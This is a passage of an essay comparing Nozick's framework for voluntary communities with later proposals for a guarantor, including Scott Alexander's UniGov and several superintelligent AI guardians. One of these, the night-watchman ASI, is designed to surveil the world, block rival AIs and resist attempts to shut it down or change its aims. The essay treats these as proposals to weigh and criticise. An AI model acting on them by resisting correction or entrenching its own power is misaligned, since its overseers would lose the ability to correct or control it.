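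In Nozick's framework, founders may plan their communities in as much detail as they like, and a planning committee will naturally consider several drafts and reject most of them. But he thought that nobody can tell beforehand who will have the best ideas, and that real people have to try communities out, because a computer simulation won't show how they work. He also thought that no one could write a complete set of rules in advance for rejecting bad communities, because people often recognise an exception only when they meet one. He therefore wanted people to filter communities through their own decisions to stay or leave.

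*Nozick, "Anarchy, State, and Utopia"*, another review of the book, concludes directly from this that the right filter is the minimal state, so all smart utopians must be closet libertarians. Nozick was more careful. He admitted in a footnote that his framework isn't the only possible filter, so the general advantages of filters don't favor it over other filters. In one of his own examples, a "genetic supermarket" lets parents choose their children's traits, so no central authority decides what future people will be like. If this upset the balance of boys and girls, he says, a government could require clinics to pair couples who want a boy with couples who want a girl. That would still be a filter, but the government running it would be doing more than a minimal state does.

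Bader also points out that the framework lets people try new ways of living but doesn't make them. If most people are too cautious to join a new community until somebody else has tested it, there may be too few experiments for the filter to select from. A government that subsidised founders might then find good communities faster.

### Stable but bad outcomes

People can also stay in a community when they could move to a better one. Bader gives four possible causes besides coercion, including the cost of moving, false beliefs and weakness of will. A weaver in the commune may prefer the city but stay because she can't take her share of the farm with her. She may wrongly believe that the city is about to collapse. Or she may know that she would be happier there and keep putting off the move.

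The fourth cause is a failure to coordinate. Suppose ten people live in two villages, five in each. In each village, three people want a tavern and two do not, and the majority decides, so both villages have taverns. An opponent who moves alone gains nothing, because the vote in the other village would then be tied, and a tie leaves the tavern open. But if both opponents in the first village moved to the second, they would win the vote there by four to three. The three tavern supporters there could then move to the first village, and all ten people would have what they wanted.

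Nozick's guarantor stops communities from holding members by force, because people held by force may not be in the community they think best. Bader argues that the same reasoning seems to apply to people who stay because of costs, mistakes, weakness of will or poor coordination. A larger state might therefore bring people closer to utopia.

The four causes don't support a larger state equally well. The tavern's opponents could sign a contract to move together, and a minimal state would enforce it. A minimal state would also punish anyone who lied to the weaver about the city, though it would do nothing about an honest mistake. Weakness of will is a poor reason for giving the guarantor more power, because the guarantor would have to decide which people secretly want to leave. Moving costs are the best reason. In *Subversive Innovation*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to Nozick, Borders considers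 the lack of a full account of these costs the framework's main problem. He adds that established systems try to raise the cost of switching to a rival. A guarantor could lower that cost by paying for people's moves, but it would have to tax somebody to do so.

The argument from best means has a deeper difficulty. Suppose the commune has one doctor, who wants to leave for the city, and the commune will collapse without her. If the guarantor forces her to stay, 199 people keep the community they think best and one person loses hers. If the aim is to bring as many people as possible as close as possible to utopia, forcing her looks like the better choice. Nozick meant rights to forbid this kind of trade. An argument about the best means to a goal can't forbid it, because any right justified that way will be overridden whenever the goal requires it. One could refuse to add up different people's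 satisfactions, but then one often couldn't say which arrangement comes closer to utopia.

Singer objected that Nozick gave too little attention to the historical circumstances in which people choose. Bader replies that the objection presupposes an outside standard for judging what people want. On Nozick's account, the members' own preferences are the standard, so nobody can call those preferences wrong.

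The reply works against a critic who thinks the weaver shouldn't want to live in a commune, but it fails if she wants to leave and can't afford to because thieves took her grandparents' land. Nothing is wrong with her preference in that case, and the theft is the only reason it is expensive to act on. She is not in her utopia even by Bader's own definition, which requires that people would stay if moving were free. At least part of Singer's objection therefore survives, and it supports helping people to move.

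### What happens when people can move

Economists have studied a version of Nozick's filter for decades. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Charles Tiebout considered services that a town provides to everyone, such as street lighting. Residents benefit whether or not they pay, so they have a reason to let their neighbours pay. Tiebout argued that movement between towns could solve this problem without politics. If people could choose among many towns with different services and taxes, competition for residents would push each town to provide the right amount of these services.

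This resembles a theorem about private markets proved in the 1950s. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2007) stresses how much that theorem assumes. Competition leads to an efficient result if nobody's conduct has side effects on outsiders, no seller has market power, and no one knows more than the people they deal with. The valley meets none of these conditions, because the town can dam the river, there are only three communities to choose from, and the elders control what their people read about the other two. Efficiency is also a weak standard. It means only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, which can be true even where one person is rich and everyone else is miserable.

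Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, used computer simulations to test whether it matters how towns govern themselves. The simulated citizens want different policies. They vote for parties, which adjust their positions to win more votes, and they move if they expect another town to serve them better. Some political institutions become less stable as a town's citizens become more varied. In the simulations, these institutions do relatively badly with only one town and relatively well with several.

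The tavern example shows how this can happen. If all ten people live in one village, majority rule always satisfies the six who want a tavern. A less stable system does worse, because it satisfies only four people whenever it closes the tavern. The two villages of five, however, are stuck with a tavern each. If an upset closes one of them for long enough, the opponents in the other village will move in and the drinkers will move out. Everyone then has what they want, which the opponents had failed to bring about together, and a majority in each village supports what it has.

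Kollman and his colleagues compare this to simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some steps in the wrong direction to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution, but accepts fewer of them as the search goes on. Similarly, as people sort themselves into towns, each town becomes more uniform and its politics settle down. In an earlier version of the work, *A Comparison of Political Institutions in a Tiebout Model*, Page, Kollman and Miller (1995) also attributed the improvement to better sorting. Other researchers have since rebuilt the model, including Seagren (2015) in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model*. According to the notes to another replication, CoMSES's *Tiebout sorting*, its results fit the original ones pretty well.

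These results give the guarantor a reason not to impose one constitution on every community, even one that works very well in a single country. They don't show that real people sort themselves this way, because the simulated citizens choose a town only for its policies, while real people also have jobs and parents to think about. American housing surveys suggest that local policy may not be people's main reason for moving.

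Historical evidence also counts against a strong version of Tiebout's theory, though not decisively. If people sort themselves by policy, communities should grow more different from one another as moving becomes cheaper. American counties instead grew more alike. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of education spending per person across counties fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. Local taxes converged too. But a county is large enough to contain many different towns, and state governments took over much of the cost of schools during this period, which would have narrowed the gaps regardless of where people moved.

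For the same reason, we can't use the figures to judge how Nozick's framework would perform. American counties lie inside a country that taxes, regulates and redistributes far more than a minimal state would. We can conclude at most that the freedom to move, in a rich country with good roads, did not make places ever more varied. This should worry defenders of the framework who rely on the filter, but it need not worry those who rely on common ground, because on that argument variety matters only if people want different things.

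### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill has recently proposed an aim that also leaves the final ideal open. He calls it viatopia, a stage at which society has not settled on a final goal but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one. He expects many huge problems to come at once when superintelligence arrives, and he thinks that solving them one by one, without a larger aim, could sacrifice the long term to quick gains. But he also opposes aiming at a detailed utopia, because most past utopias look dreadful to us now.

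MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but can see that a good education will help. A society could likewise seek things useful for almost any future, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. He offers this list as provisional.

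Nozick and MacAskill both distrust blueprints, but they would judge success differently. Nozick's framework is meant to last, and it succeeds if each person is in the community they think best, whereas MacAskill's viatopia is an intermediate stage that succeeds only if what comes later is good. Viatopia is therefore justified as a means, which makes firm limits on the guarantor hard to defend, as in the case of the doctor. If reflection makes a near-best future more likely, viatopia's guarantor has a reason to pay for schools and public debate, and perhaps to lift the religious town's ban on books, which Nozick's guarantor would have to leave in place.

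## Lists of rules from Nozick to the night-watchman ASI

Nozick came closest to listing the guarantor's duties on pages 329 to 331 of his book, where he names the central authority's tasks in passing while discussing problems that the framework leaves unsolved. Later writers have been more explicit, and most of their lists are longer.

A longer list isn't necessarily more intrusive, so it helps to sort the items into three kinds. A prohibition is something that communities, or anyone else under the guarantor, may not do. A service is something the guarantor must supply even if nobody is breaking a rule. A power is something the guarantor may do to enforce the rest, such as watching or taxing people. To compare the lists fairly, one can keep each author's own divisions, split an item only when it mixes two kinds, and count a repeated item once. Limits on the guarantor itself, such as a term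 of office, fit none of the three kinds and aren't counted.

### Nozick's four tasks

Nozick saw the central authority's major role as keeping the framework operating, for example by stopping communities that invade others or seize their people and goods. It also has to settle, "in some reasonable fashion", the conflicts that communities can't resolve peacefully themselves, and to enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick didn't say who should ensure that children learn about other ways of life, but he raised the matter while discussing the authority's tasks, and it is hard to see who else could make a reluctant community comply. That makes two prohibitions (on invading others and on holding people who want to leave) and two services (settling disputes and informing children).

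Nozick did not list the authority's powers. He assumed that it would be strong enough to do its job, and set aside the question of how to control it because he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations and checks and balances. He also did not settle the details of how members may leave a community. A member may have promised to use her skills in the community that paid for her training, her family may depend on her, or the community may want to punish her for an offence. Even without such ties, it is unclear what she may take with her. Nozick expected the principles here to be complicated.

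Nozick doubted that anyone could write a complete list of rules. Many utopians have hoped for principles that all people of good will would accept, that give clear guidance in particular cases, and that cover every problem that will come up. Nozick did not assume that such principles exist, so he did not expect politics to wither away. Different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other's results. But he wanted it settled in advance that the framework would be voluntary.

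Nozick kept his list short partly by leaving matters to contract. Suppose a man has lived in a commune for thirty years when it votes to ban music. He could have avoided a commune that already had this rule, but escaping it now would mean giving up his home and friends. Nozick considered having the wider society choose a preferred structure for communities and require any community that moves away from it to compensate dissenters. He dropped the idea as unnecessary because people can write the same compensation into their contracts when they join and use the money to pay for leaving.

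This makes one rule unnecessary, but it helps only people who thought of the clause and could get the community to agree to it. It also gives the guarantor many contracts to enforce. Nozick doesn't mention this work in his three pages, since enforcing contracts is already one of the minimal state's ordinary duties, along with stopping fraud. Adding these two duties raises his total from four to six.

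### UniGov's twelve items

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar arrangement starting from a different problem in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Liberal governments forbid people to harm each other and otherwise leave them alone. Alexander distinguishes a strict version of this principle, which covers little more than violence and theft, from a loose version that also covers indirect harms. For example, a tobacco billboard may lead more people to smoke, and when Alexander was on a diet, he couldn't resist the free donuts that coworkers left open in the doctors' lounge. He takes such harms seriously, but once a government may act on them, every faction can argue endlessly that its opponents' way of life damages society.

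He solves this by letting each community choose its own version of the principle. In his story, a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservatives create communities that show only wholesome films, admirers of Ayn Rand create ones without any business regulation, and dieters create ones where nobody may leave donuts lying around. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, over all of them.

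UniGov forbids communities to make war on each other, and every community contributes to an army that stops anyone who tries. The same army enforces a rule against conduct that harms people outside the community. Alexander's example is a community whose carbon emissions threaten to destroy others through global warming. UniGov also protects communities from information they don't want. If one community avoids media that objectify women, the others may not broadcast such media to it, and nobody may bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without modern technology.

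Alexander considers children UniGov's most important task. He imagines a conservative Christian community in which a couple's daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy, which will fly her to another community for free, and UniGov will burn down any city that uses the slightest coercion to keep her. Younger children may not know that they can leave, or may have learned to think leaving is wicked. So UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class from a UniGov teacher about the other communities and how to ask to leave. The list of communities starts with a neutral capital that UniGov runs itself and that admits anyone, and ends with the offer of a ship to those who can gather enough support to found their own community.

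UniGov also collects taxes, and it charges extra to people who move opportunistically, such as parents who raise their children in a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave as soon as the children have grown up. Alexander suggests that the extra money go to UniGov. He first considered making these people keep subsidising the community they left, but that rule could force the lesbian to support the Christians who had oppressed her.

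This adds up to five prohibitions, four services and three powers, or twelve items to Nozick's four. Alexander mentions Nozick's similar idea and says that UniGov does "very very little" apart from its work with children and its evening out of taxes. But even without the child-rearing laws, the class, the taxes and the charge on opportunistic movers, eight items remain, twice Nozick's total. They include regulating emissions, policing broadcasts, running a city and giving away ships, which go well beyond a night watchman's job. Alexander adds that people choose any further government for themselves. This is true of the rules inside each community, but nobody in the archipelago can opt out of UniGov's twelve items.

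Some of the additions are useful, though. Under Alexander's rules, the religious town in the valley may keep out the city's books and broadcasts, but its children must attend a class where they learn that the city exists. The adults keep the isolation they chose, and their children still find out that they could live differently. Nozick saw that children might not learn about other ways to live, but he left the problem unsolved. Parents who moved to the town to keep such knowledge from their children will see the class as the interference they wanted to escape.

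### Goertzel's nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a "mildly superhuman" AI to guard against dangerous technology, not to protect a variety of communities. He argued that nobody can halt technology, and that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. By "mildly superhuman" he meant about as far above us as we are above apes. He chose that level because nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably respect human values.

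His nanny has access to worldwide surveillance and controls a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. Only two of its seven preprogrammed goals concern what it does in the world. It should help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things like food and housing, and it should prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. The other five restrain the nanny itself. It is strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must also stay open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

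The nanny's list therefore contains one prohibition, one service and two powers, the same total as Nozick's. But its remit is enormous, because it includes abolishing scarcity, which no government has come close to doing. The seven goals don't mention war or terrorism, although Goertzel worried about what terrorists could do with the help of a few hundred brilliant young scientists. The nanny would presumably stop such terrorists as part of its general purpose of keeping things under control, which is not one of the goals.

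The physicist Max Tegmark described two more AI guarantors in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His "benevolent dictator" divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, and people choose where to live. Some rules hold everywhere, including bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. This resembles Nozick's framework, except that the AI lays out the sectors. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" prevents anyone from creating another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible. Enforcing this one rule would still require it to know about every serious AI project in the world.

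### A night watchman for the great powers

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a plan for a world in which several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing to build superintelligence. Its author assumes that researchers have largely solved AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The world could still be very dangerous. A country that was falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage, and if many people had access to powerful AI, small groups might release engineered viruses. Under the proposal, the leading powers would therefore agree to build one ASI to keep the peace while humanity decided what to do next. The author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, with essentially the same name, in 2022.

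The night watchman has seven responsibilities. The first is to keep the peace by preventing invasions, genocide and bioterrorism, while nation-states still handle ordinary murders. For this it needs surveillance, which should be as unintrusive as the job allows. It must also prevent competing ASIs, either by stopping the training of dangerous systems or by auditing them. The night watchman keeps improving itself so that it can safely allow others to build more capable AI, instead of holding them back forever. The fourth is to resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the powers agreed on when they created it.

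The other three responsibilities go beyond keeping the peace in the ordinary sense. One is to stop premature claims to space. Suppose England had signed a treaty in 1700 that gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. We wouldn't accept that treaty today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for us and had no idea how much they were giving away. For the same reasons, if Singapore bought a large part of the universe from other countries and sent out probes to colonise it, the night watchman would stop the probes. It would also prevent other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that are practically impossible to change, such as a permanent dictatorship enforced by AI. Lastly, it would prevent underhanded negotiation, such as the United States threatening to draw lots of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal.

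The list has six prohibitions, two powers and no services, counting surveillance as one power and auditing and self-improvement together as the other. The essay claims that some version of this plan could get the support of every major power and would lock in almost nothing.

The case for broad support relies on bargaining. The powers would negotiate a written specification of the night watchman's duties and check that the finished system followed it. If China would agree only with an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, the author would consider granting it sad but perhaps necessary. The essay compares the negotiations to those over the American constitution, in which the states compromised even on the slave trade because nearly any union seemed better to them than none.

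That comparison is a good reason to expect a deal, but also to worry about its terms. The states got their union at the expense of enslaved people, who had no say in the bargain, and the great powers could likewise agree on a night watchman at Taiwan's expense. Such a bargain may satisfy everyone strong enough to block it. But Nozick's framework needs a guarantor that also protects communities too weak to block a deal, and the great powers would be most likely to trade those communities away.

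Even the great powers might not agree to a night watchman. A commenter on the essay pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing they can go to war as a last resort. If the night watchman bans war, much depends on what happens when talks fail. On Earth, everyone could keep what they already own. Nobody owns anything in space yet, so the powers might have to settle ownership there before they could agree to the night watchman, and the essay hoped to leave that question for later.

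The claim that the plan locks in almost nothing is plausible for the night watchman's peacekeeping role, since it would not decide how people use the universe. The author admits that some wordings could cause lock-in. If the specification named the United States and China, for example, they would keep their special role even if hardly anybody lived there any more. But careful wording won't remove the whole problem, because the arrangement itself would be very hard to undo. The night watchman can block any rival and resists changes to its own aims, and under the essay's proposal people could amend its duties only with the consensus of the major powers.

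### A nightwatchman for every star

Forethought, by contrast, calls its own proposal "a lock-in event", which it accepts because it thinks the alternative is worse. A single rogue star system could harm all the others in three ways. It could waste a lot of resources in a race to grab as many as possible, run a reckless experiment that destroys everything, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought's example of the second is triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. It cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that triggering this deliberately is possible. Each system might be very unlikely to do any of these things, but with billions of galaxies and millions of stars in each, Forethought considers it nearly certain that some would.

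The nightwatchman therefore enforces a code with three parts. Everyone must respect property rights, nobody may destroy the universe, and nobody may create astronomical suffering. Forethought then describes how this would work in seven provisions:

- Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman.
- The nightwatchman stays stronger than anyone else in the colony. It may need to monitor industry there and make sure that any new ASI is either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it.
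- No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, or in breach of the rules against wasteful races.
- The nightwatchman stops whatever the code prohibits, which probably requires audits of how people use computers and other resources.
- If people in different star systems want a binding contract, it can monitor and enforce one.
- It may also collect taxes and spend them on public goods.
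- It accepts changes to its policies from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for.

The provision about contracts would be useful for trade across great distances. Without it, someone on Earth who traded favours with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy might keep their side of the bargain for two million years before learning that the partner had cheated.

The three-part code contains three prohibitions, and the bans on probes without a nightwatchman, on wasteful races and on ASIs that could interfere with the nightwatchman bring the total to six. The list also includes three powers (superior force, audits and taxes) and two services (contracts and public goods), though Forethought is unsure about both services. The count excludes the last provision because it is about changing the guarantor.

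Forethought builds on a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project published it in July and classes the supplement as speculative analysis. The supplement briefly suggests that probes might carry a nightwatchman to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. By late August, Forethought had given this nightwatchman the much longer list of duties above.

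The supplement has other rules, some of which are hard to state. It acknowledges that even advanced ASI might have to think hard about where exactly the bounds of torture and slavery lie, a point that a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* noted with approval. It also discusses market and democratic procedures for deciding which acts are harmful enough to prevent, so its list of rules could keep growing after the guarantor was in place.

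Its treatment of property has caused more disagreement. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, and some buy other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that a thousand galaxies can support about a thousand times as many years of life as one, so wealth at the time of the first powerful AI would determine how long people live. The essay compares the plan with the privatisations in post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners soon gained control. It proposes banning the sale of claims on space altogether, whereas the supplement considers only a waiting period before people can sell.

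This dispute shows that a short rule about property can leave a lot undecided. If a family sells its galaxy and the grandchildren refuse to hand it over, a nightwatchman that allows sales will treat them as thieves, while one that forbids sales will protect them against the buyer.

### Which kinds of rule grow

| Proposal | Prohibitions | Services | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | 2: invasion and seizure; holding members who want to leave | 2: settling disputes; informing children | 0 |
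| Alexander | 5: war; harmful spillovers; unwanted information; holding members; breaches of the child-rearing laws | 4: free transport out; compulsory class; neutral capital; ships for founders | 3: common army; charge on opportunistic movers; taxes |
| Goertzel | 1: technologies that threaten the nanny's work | 1: helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | 2: surveillance; control of robots and infrastructure |
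| *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* | 6: large-scale aggression and catastrophes; competing ASIs; tampering with the night watchman; premature claims to space; other lock-in; underhanded negotiation | 0 | 2: surveillance; auditing other AIs and improving itself |
| Forethought | 6: violating property rights; destroying the universe; astronomical suffering; ASIs that could interfere; probes without a nightwatchman; wasteful races | 2: enforcing contracts; public goods | 3: superior force; audits; taxes |

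Alexander lists more prohibitions, services and powers than Nozick. The two recent ASI proposals have three times as many prohibitions as Nozick, but no more services.

Many of the new prohibitions protect the guarantor. The night watchman forbids competing ASIs and any tampering with itself, and Forethought's version forbids ASIs that could interfere with it and probes that travel without it. Each proposal also has a rule about space that nobody owns yet, where Nozick's ban on seizing other people's assets doesn't apply. Nozick's guarantor would surely also have stopped anyone from destroying the universe, since that is an extreme form of aggression.

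The remaining bans, on lock-in, underhanded negotiation and astronomical suffering, are harder to derive from Nozick's list. The ban on suffering changes the framework most because it applies to what a community does within its own borders, where Nozick relied mainly on people's freedom to leave.

It is harder to say whether the guarantor's powers have grown. Nozick's guarantor would need armed force to stop an invasion and money to pay for that force, so Alexander's army and taxes may only spell out what Nozick took for granted. But surveillance on this scale is an addition, because a guarantor that has to prevent an engineered plague needs to know about it beforehand, while Nozick's could wait until the town's militia set out for the commune.

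The most important difference is that neither of the recent ASI proposals requires communities to let their members leave or provides for telling children about the alternatives. The night watchman is meant to deal with threats between states, and Forethought wants the people of each star system to govern themselves however they wish, as long as they avoid a few very serious harms. Forethought also describes its proposal as a platform for many systems of governance, so somebody could add a right to leave later. Without one, these guarantors would defend a community's borders even if its own members were prisoners inside them. They would preserve many communities, but they would not maintain Nozick's framework, in which people can also choose among those communities.

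The totals depend on how one divides the rules. The night watchman has one task, maintaining world peace, if one goes by its summary. It has seven if one counts the essay's headings, eight by the method used in the table, and ten if invasion, genocide and bioterrorism count separately. Goertzel's single service becomes six if one counts disease, death, and shortages of food, water, housing and computers separately. Alexander's child-rearing laws count as one item, although a real code of them might fill a book. The difference between Alexander's twelve items and Forethought's eleven is therefore meaningless.

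Some comparisons hold however one counts the rules. Neither of the two recent ASI lists includes a right to leave. Alexander includes everything on Nozick's list except a way of settling disputes, since he names no court, and he adds a great deal that Nozick left out.

Particular cases are a better way to compare the lists than totals. Suppose again that the town's elders are holding a woman who wants to move to the city. Nozick's guarantor and UniGov would free her, but the two ASIs would not, unless someone could argue that her case fell under a rule such as the one against lock-in. If the city broadcasts its films into the town, only UniGov has a rule against it. If the town dams the river, Nozick's guarantor settles the dispute and UniGov stops the damage. Forethought's nightwatchman would first need to know who owns the water, and the night watchman would probably do nothing until the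 two sides were close to a serious war. If the commune secretly starts building a superintelligence, both ASIs would intervene at once, while Nozick and Alexander have no rule against it until the commune uses it against its neighbours.

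## Preventing aggression and settling disputes between communities

The rule against attacking other communities is the easiest on these lists to state, and its clearest case needs no interpretation. If the town's militia marches on the commune with rifles, the guarantor turns it back.

The town might ask why the guarantor bans attacks instead of charging for them, and offer to pay for every injury and broken fence, plus something extra. Nozick considered this kind of offer between individuals and answered that some acts frighten people even when they know they will be fully compensated. Someone who hears that a stranger may take his car next month and cover all his costs doesn't spend the month afraid, but he probably does if he hears that the stranger may break his arm and pay him $500 more than full compensation. People who are never attacked feel this fear too, and nobody compensates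 them. A raid on the commune would also frighten the city, so paying the commune isn't enough.

Fear helps explain the ban on aggression, but it doesn't define aggression. Suppose twenty unarmed men from the town walk into one of the commune's fields, put up tents and start ploughing. The commune's members drag them out, and somebody breaks a wrist. The commune is the aggressor if aggression means using force first, but if it means entering someone else's land without permission, the men are the aggressors unless the land is theirs. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raised this problem about night watchmen in general, asking whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence. Libertarians often answer that force is aggression when it violates somebody's rights, but the two sides in a border war usually disagree about those rights.

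The same commenter asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, which would be law enforcement if Taiwan is a Chinese province but a small invasion if it is a country. The essay's author would reluctantly allow an exception for Taiwan. The author also considers a version of the plan in which China and the United States each build a night watchman to oversee the other side. The American system might then try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese system tried to stop the American one from intervening. The author leaves open how to resolve this.

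A guarantor could set aside the question of rightful ownership and define the aggressor as whoever tries to take over a place without the agreement of those who control it. By this test, the squatters are at fault because the commune was farming the field, and China's police are at fault because Taiwan's own government runs the island. This is probably the best definition available, since it doesn't depend on anyone's ideal of a good society, but it favors people who hold land over people who have lost it.

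It also gives no clear answer when control is divided. Suppose a third of the town's families declare their street a separate community. If the guarantor regards the elders as controlling the street, it will let them put down the revolt. If it regards the families as controlling their own houses, it has redrawn the border. In the commenter's version of this case, a persecuted ethnic group tries to secede. The night watchman is supposed to prevent genocide, but that duty doesn't settle whether it should defend the new border afterwards.

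### Borders and property

A test based on control needs a record of who controlled what on a certain date. The simplest choice is the day the guarantor starts work, but this would make every earlier conquest permanent and create a dangerous incentive to seize land before that day. If the great powers agreed in June to use the borders as they stood the following January, communities could keep whatever they seized in the months between. An earlier date would remove this incentive, but it would reopen any quarrel people had settled since then.

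Mistakes in the map would also last longer than they used to, because nobody could ignore a map that a superintelligence enforced. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. Another commenter on the night-watchman essay noted that the two countries often renegotiated the treaty and that the rest of the world almost completely ignored it.

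The alternative is to ask how people acquired what they hold, which requires a theory of how anyone first comes to own anything. John Locke argued that people acquire unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. But he kept Locke's condition that someone who takes an unowned thing must leave "enough and as good" for others.

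Read strictly, this condition seems to rule out all property. Suppose the commune's founders took the last free land in the valley. They left the next arrivals worse off, with no land to claim, so the founders' claim fails. Whoever took land just before the founders therefore left them with nothing they could validly claim, so that claim fails too. The same reasoning defeats each earlier claim, back to the first settler's. Nozick avoided this result by weakening the condition. Newcomers can't complain merely because there is no land left to claim, but they can complain if they are worse off because they may no longer use what they once could. He also weighed the general benefits of private property against their loss. He said that the question of what to compare their position with needed more investigation than he could give it.

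Nozick pointed out that people who believe in collective property, like capitalists, need a theory of property rights. A commune must be able to explain why the people who live on its land, and not people elsewhere, may decide how to use it.

Nozick holds that, under the weaker condition, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other water holes dried up later through no fault of his. If a drought left the town with the only water in the valley, its property right would be limited in the same way, and the guarantor would have to let the commune drink. A rule that only protected existing holdings would require the guarantor to defend the town's wells while its neighbours died of thirst. So even a short rule about property needs an exception for emergencies, and somebody has to decide when a drought is bad enough for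 the exception to apply.

### A tannery on the river

Communities can also seriously harm each other without sending anyone across a border. Suppose the town runs a tannery that earns 100 a year and washes its waste into the river. The city downstream spends 60 a year on cleaning the water and treating the sick. A filter would cost 40 a year and end the damage.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that harms like the town's apparent harm to the city are symmetric. Langlois (2022), in *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal*, explains this with Coase's example of a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbs the physician next door. Giving the confectioner a right to make noise harms the physician, but giving the physician a right to quiet harms the confectioner. When bargaining is easy, they can reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the right.

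The same is true of the river. If the city has a right to clean water, the town will buy the filter, because this costs less than paying for the damage or closing the tannery. The town keeps 60 a year, and the city loses nothing. If the town has a right to discharge waste, the city might offer it 50 a year to install the filter. The town then has 110, and the city pays 50 to avoid a loss of 60. The river is clean either way, but by assigning the right, the guarantor decides which community is 50 a year richer.

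The economist Armen Alchian, whose view Langlois discusses, would side with the city because the waste physically enters its property. Nozick reached a similar result. He thought a society should permit pollution whose benefits exceed its costs, and that those who benefit from it should compensate those it harms. For example, airlines and their passengers should pay for the noise that lowers the value of houses near an airport.

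To apply this rule, the guarantor has to know how large the damage is. It can't rely on the two communities for this, because the town has a reason to understate the damage and the city has a reason to overstate it. The guarantor therefore needs its own gauges in the river, and its own doctors who can tell whether the tannery is making people ill.

A ban on pollution also needs a threshold. Banning every unwanted drop of waste would stop almost all industry, but Nozick saw that in a tradition where stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to explain why a little pollution or a small risk does not. The problem is hardest when many harmless acts add up. Suppose a river can carry ten units of waste a day before anybody falls ill, and twelve workshops each release one. The water would be safe if any two of them stopped, so banning all twelve would be too strict, but there is still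 the question of which two should stop.

Nozick argued that a private protection agency has no right to choose which of its clients' neighbours may continue, because it has only the powers its clients transfer to it and none of them has that right. He mentioned the economist J. H. Dales's proposal to sell transferable permits to pollute. This would solve the problem, but somebody would still have to set the total number of permits. In the valley, the town might accept some illness for the sake of jobs while the city accepted none. A guarantor that sets one limit for both is making policy for them, which exceeds the role of a night-watchman state.

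Payment may settle a dispute over damaged water or houses, but it is less clear whether it can when lives are at risk. Suppose a town's dam has a one in a thousand chance of bursting each year and would kill 500 people in the city below if it burst, an average of half a death a year. The guarantor could ban the dam, make the town pay if it bursts, or make the town pay everyone who lives below it. Payment after a flood does little for those killed, and paying everyone at risk requires putting a price on each person's share of the danger. Nozick found no principled point at which a risk becomes a violation of rights.

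If the guarantor bans the dam, the city may owe the town compensation. Nozick thought that when people forbid an activity because it might harm them, they should compensate anyone whom the ban seriously disadvantages. Someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive should get help with the cost of taxis, but a manufacturer who loses his most profitable process should get nothing if he has other good ones. The town's claim would depend on whether it could live reasonably well without the dam.

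Carbon emissions combine these difficulties. Nozick imagined a polluter who costs every American twenty cents. None of them would gain by suing alone, so he suggested letting law firms sue on behalf of the whole public and keep part of the damages that nobody claimed. This might work against one large polluter, but with carbon, almost every victim is also an emitter, and no court could trace a flood to the commune's tractors. Alexander's UniGov is allowed to send its army against offending communities, but it would still need to set a limit on emissions. Nozick's own discussion covers only effects on property, and nobody owns the atmosphere. He considered it undesirable for someone to turn the sky grey-green without touching anyone's land, but he offered no rule against it.

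### Offence and unwanted messages

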